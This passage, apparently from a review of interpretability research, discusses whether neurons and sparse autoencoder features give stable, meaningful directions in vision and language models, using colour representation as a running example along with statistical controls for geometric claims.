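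Experiments on image networks support this. Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, found that activations tend to line up with the axes that the activation function singles out, and traced this alignment to the function itself. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) describes a convolutional network with 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10. After a random rotation of its activations, retraining could not undo the rotation, and accuracy fell significantly.

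Researchers disagree more about whether separately trained networks end up with the same neurons. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) reports that the neurons of two image networks matched less and less well as one network's axes were rotated, even when the networks had different designs or training images. But *On Privileged and Convergent Bases* reports that in all but the narrowest networks, trained neurons matched one another less well than untrained ones did. These results are compatible because the first paper compares neurons with random mixtures of neurons, while the second compares trained networks with untrained ones. A network's neurons can match another network's better than a random set of axes would and still differ a lot from run to run.

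The same rotation test gives a small effect in language models. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) matched each neuron in one model to the best-correlated neuron in another, then measured the correlation on sentences they had not used for the matching. The average correlation was 0.27 with the models' own axes and 0.25 after a full random rotation. The drop appeared in all 12 comparisons, so it is real, but most of the correlation remains after the rotation.

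The strongest evidence for neurons comes from circuits, small sets of units that carry out a particular task. Arora and colleagues studied how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects, as in "the parents are". They ranked the neurons by estimated effect on the choice of verb, kept the top ones, and set the others to their average activation. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's preference almost perfectly, and sparse autoencoder features did no better.

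Each layer of a transformer contains a block that computes weighted sums, applies a non-linearity, and mixes the results with a second set of weighted sums. When Arora and colleagues measured neurons before this final mixing, the circuits they built were about 100 times smaller than when they measured after it. They suggest that this is because the non-linearity acts on each of the earlier values separately, which favours lining those values up with individual features, while nothing similar applies to the mixed values.

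This argument applies directly to convolutional networks such as InceptionV1, where ReLU acts on every neuron in the layers that researchers study, and it is a good reason to take neurons for hues and curves seriously. In vision transformers, it covers only the neurons inside the blocks. The vectors that pass between blocks come from weighted sums, as do the converted vectors in which Savietto and colleagues measured 100 hues. The individual entries of these vectors may mean little, even if the hue circle is real. The circuit result also comes from grammar in text and may not hold for colour. A comparable test would look for the smallest set of neurons that preserves a vision transformer's answers about colour.

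### Opposite directions with unrelated meanings

A shortage of neurons can give two colours opposite codes by accident. Suppose a layer has four on-off neurons and represents each of six colours by switching on two of them. There are six ways to choose two neurons from four, so every colour gets its own pair. Red might be (1, 1, 0, 0) and green (0, 0, 1, 1). Subtracting the mean, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), gives red a cosine of -1 with green and 0 with each of the other four colours.

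The layer therefore has three pairs of perfect opposites, whatever the colours are. If the colours are red, green, yellow, blue, black and white, and the network assigns them at random, red has a one-in-five chance of being opposite green. The chance that all three of Hering's pairs appear together is one in 15.

Elhage and colleagues found similar accidental pairs in their small networks, and there is some evidence of them in a full-sized language model, Gemma 2 2B. In 2025, researchers examined sparse autoencoder features in this model. They picked 20 pairs of features with opposite meanings and found that their cosines averaged about the same as those of random pairs. They also searched for the pairs whose directions were most nearly opposite. In one layer, the top pair had a cosine of -0.99 and consisted of a feature for "Great" in titles and phrases and a feature for questions about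 measurements.

Closeness was no more reliable as a sign of related meaning. The two most similar directions in that layer had a cosine similarity of 0.92, but one was labelled as being about the weather and the other about scientific terminology.

It is less clear that limited room caused these results. The model's vectors have 2,304 entries, and random directions in a space that large have cosines mostly within 0.04 of zero, so a value of -0.99 is not a coincidence. The two features could be halves of a single quantity, like the near-opposite pairs that other researchers found among Gemma 2's most active features, and their automatic labels could be missing what they share. Cammarata, who rejects superposition as an explanation for InceptionV1's neurons, would presumably look for a hidden connection here too. Still, the experiment shows that one cannot infer opposite meanings from opposite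 directions, or the reverse.

### Features that change between training runs

A sparse autoencoder can learn different features each time it is trained, even on the same activations. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested how much this matters in two vision encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP. In each of three settings, Li trained five autoencoders that differed only in their random starting point. Li then paired each feature in one autoencoder with a feature in another, choosing the pairs so that their decoder directions agreed as closely as possible overall.

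Li then removed a feature from the encoder's activations, separately removed its partner, and compared how each removal changed the encoder's output. A pair passed if the two changes differed by at most half the size of the first change.

| Setting | Pairs that passed | Features that passed with all four other autoencoders |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6, 6,144 features | 12% | 8% |
| SigLIP, layer 11, 6,144 features | 41% | 33% |
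| DINOv2, layer 11, 3,072 features | 70% | 58% |

No pair passed when Li shuffled the partners, so even 12% is far above chance. The pass rate also depends on the autoencoder's size. In layer 11 of DINOv2, 70% of pairs passed with 3,072 features, but only about 41% passed with 6,144.

Features with similar directions did not always have similar effects. In layer 6 of DINOv2, 208 of the 512 pairs with closely matching encoder and decoder directions failed. As a check, Li made copies of the autoencoders that kept every decoder direction but shuffled the encoder weights among the features. The paired decoder directions were identical, but none of the 640 pairs passed, because the features were now active on different parts of the images.

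A hue circle shows how this can happen without any change in the network. Suppose two autoencoders each divide the same circle among six features, but the second set is shifted by 30 degrees. The first has a feature for red, while the nearest features in the second are for orange and pink. Their directions each have a cosine of 0.87 with the red one, which looks like a good match, but they respond most to other hues. As Olah explains in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), every point on such a curve has its own direction, and none is privileged.

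For colours, the plane containing the hue features may therefore be more stable than the features themselves. Li cites a study by Gerasimov and colleagues in which groups of directions recurred across runs although single features did not. But this doesn't explain all the failures. When Li replaced the partner with the best weighted combination of all the second autoencoder's features, the number of passing pairs in the third setting rose only from 1,790 to 1,852 out of 2,560.

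### Image features and text features

A concept can also have one direction for images and another for words. In *Same Concept, Different Directions*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) studied four models that, like CLIP, place images and captions in a shared space. They trained one sparse autoencoder on the image vectors and another on the caption vectors, then looked for pairs of features, one from each autoencoder, that tended to be active for an image and its caption.

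These features usually pointed in different directions. The cosine similarity between the image and text features was 0.58 for baseball and 0.50 for policemen. Features that were more often active together were closer in direction, but even the best-matched pairs did not generally point the same way. Li's results show that two autoencoders trained on the same images would also learn somewhat different features, so some of the difference may come from the method.

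The gap can make a list of features misleading. Lee and colleagues prove that when image and text directions differ, an autoencoder trained on both will give each direction its own feature if it has enough capacity. A researcher might then find one feature for the colour red in pictures and another for the word "red", and wrongly conclude that the model treats them as unrelated.

A model could use different directions for colours in text and in images and still arrange the colours the same way. If the text directions were a rotated copy of the image directions, red would be exactly as close to orange in both. Researchers can test this by comparing the pairwise cosines between colour words with those between colour patches. Without that comparison, results from colour words or written hex codes are weak evidence about how a model arranges colours in images.

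### Checks for a claim of similarity or contrast

Shuffling the colour labels shows how often an arrangement would appear by chance. Six colours can be divided into opposite pairs in only 15 ways, so a match would occur by chance about 7% of the time, which is above the usual 5% limit for a significant result. With eight colours there are 105 ways, so a match would be much stronger evidence.

Probes need a similar control. If a probe can pick out an arbitrary group, such as red circles and blue squares, as easily as it can pick out red objects, its success with red shows only that the objects have distinguishable representations in the layer. The control would reveal this problem in both the local code and the small dense code. In the compositional code, no linear probe can separate red circles and blue squares from the other two objects.

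The baseline can also differ between properties, so *Beyond Object-Level Alignment* (2026), a comparison of brains and vision networks, scores each property against its own shuffled version. Lower scores are better. The distinction between animate and inanimate things scored 0.39, and the other five main properties scored between 0.52 and 0.72.

An arrangement should also reappear when researchers retrain the network or any autoencoder or probe used to measure it. But networks trained on the same photographs in the same RGB format could all learn a red-green pairing from their input, so at least some of them should be trained on different images or in a different colour format.

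Finally, the geometry should predict the effects of changing the activations. In a small test of this in the Gemma 2 experiment, adding the feature for "sad" made 8 of 20 replies to "How are you?" sad, whereas subtracting the feature for "happy" made only 2 of 20 sad. If the model had stored sadness as the reverse of happiness, the two changes should have had similar effects.

The same test would work for colour. An experimenter could subtract the green direction from a vision-language model's representation of a grey patch and ask the model what colour the patch is. If red is the reverse of green, the model should answer "red". If its colours form a circle like the HSV wheel, where magenta lies across from green, it should answer "pink" or "purple". If red and green have separate directions and neither is the negative of any colour's direction, the answer should still be "grey".
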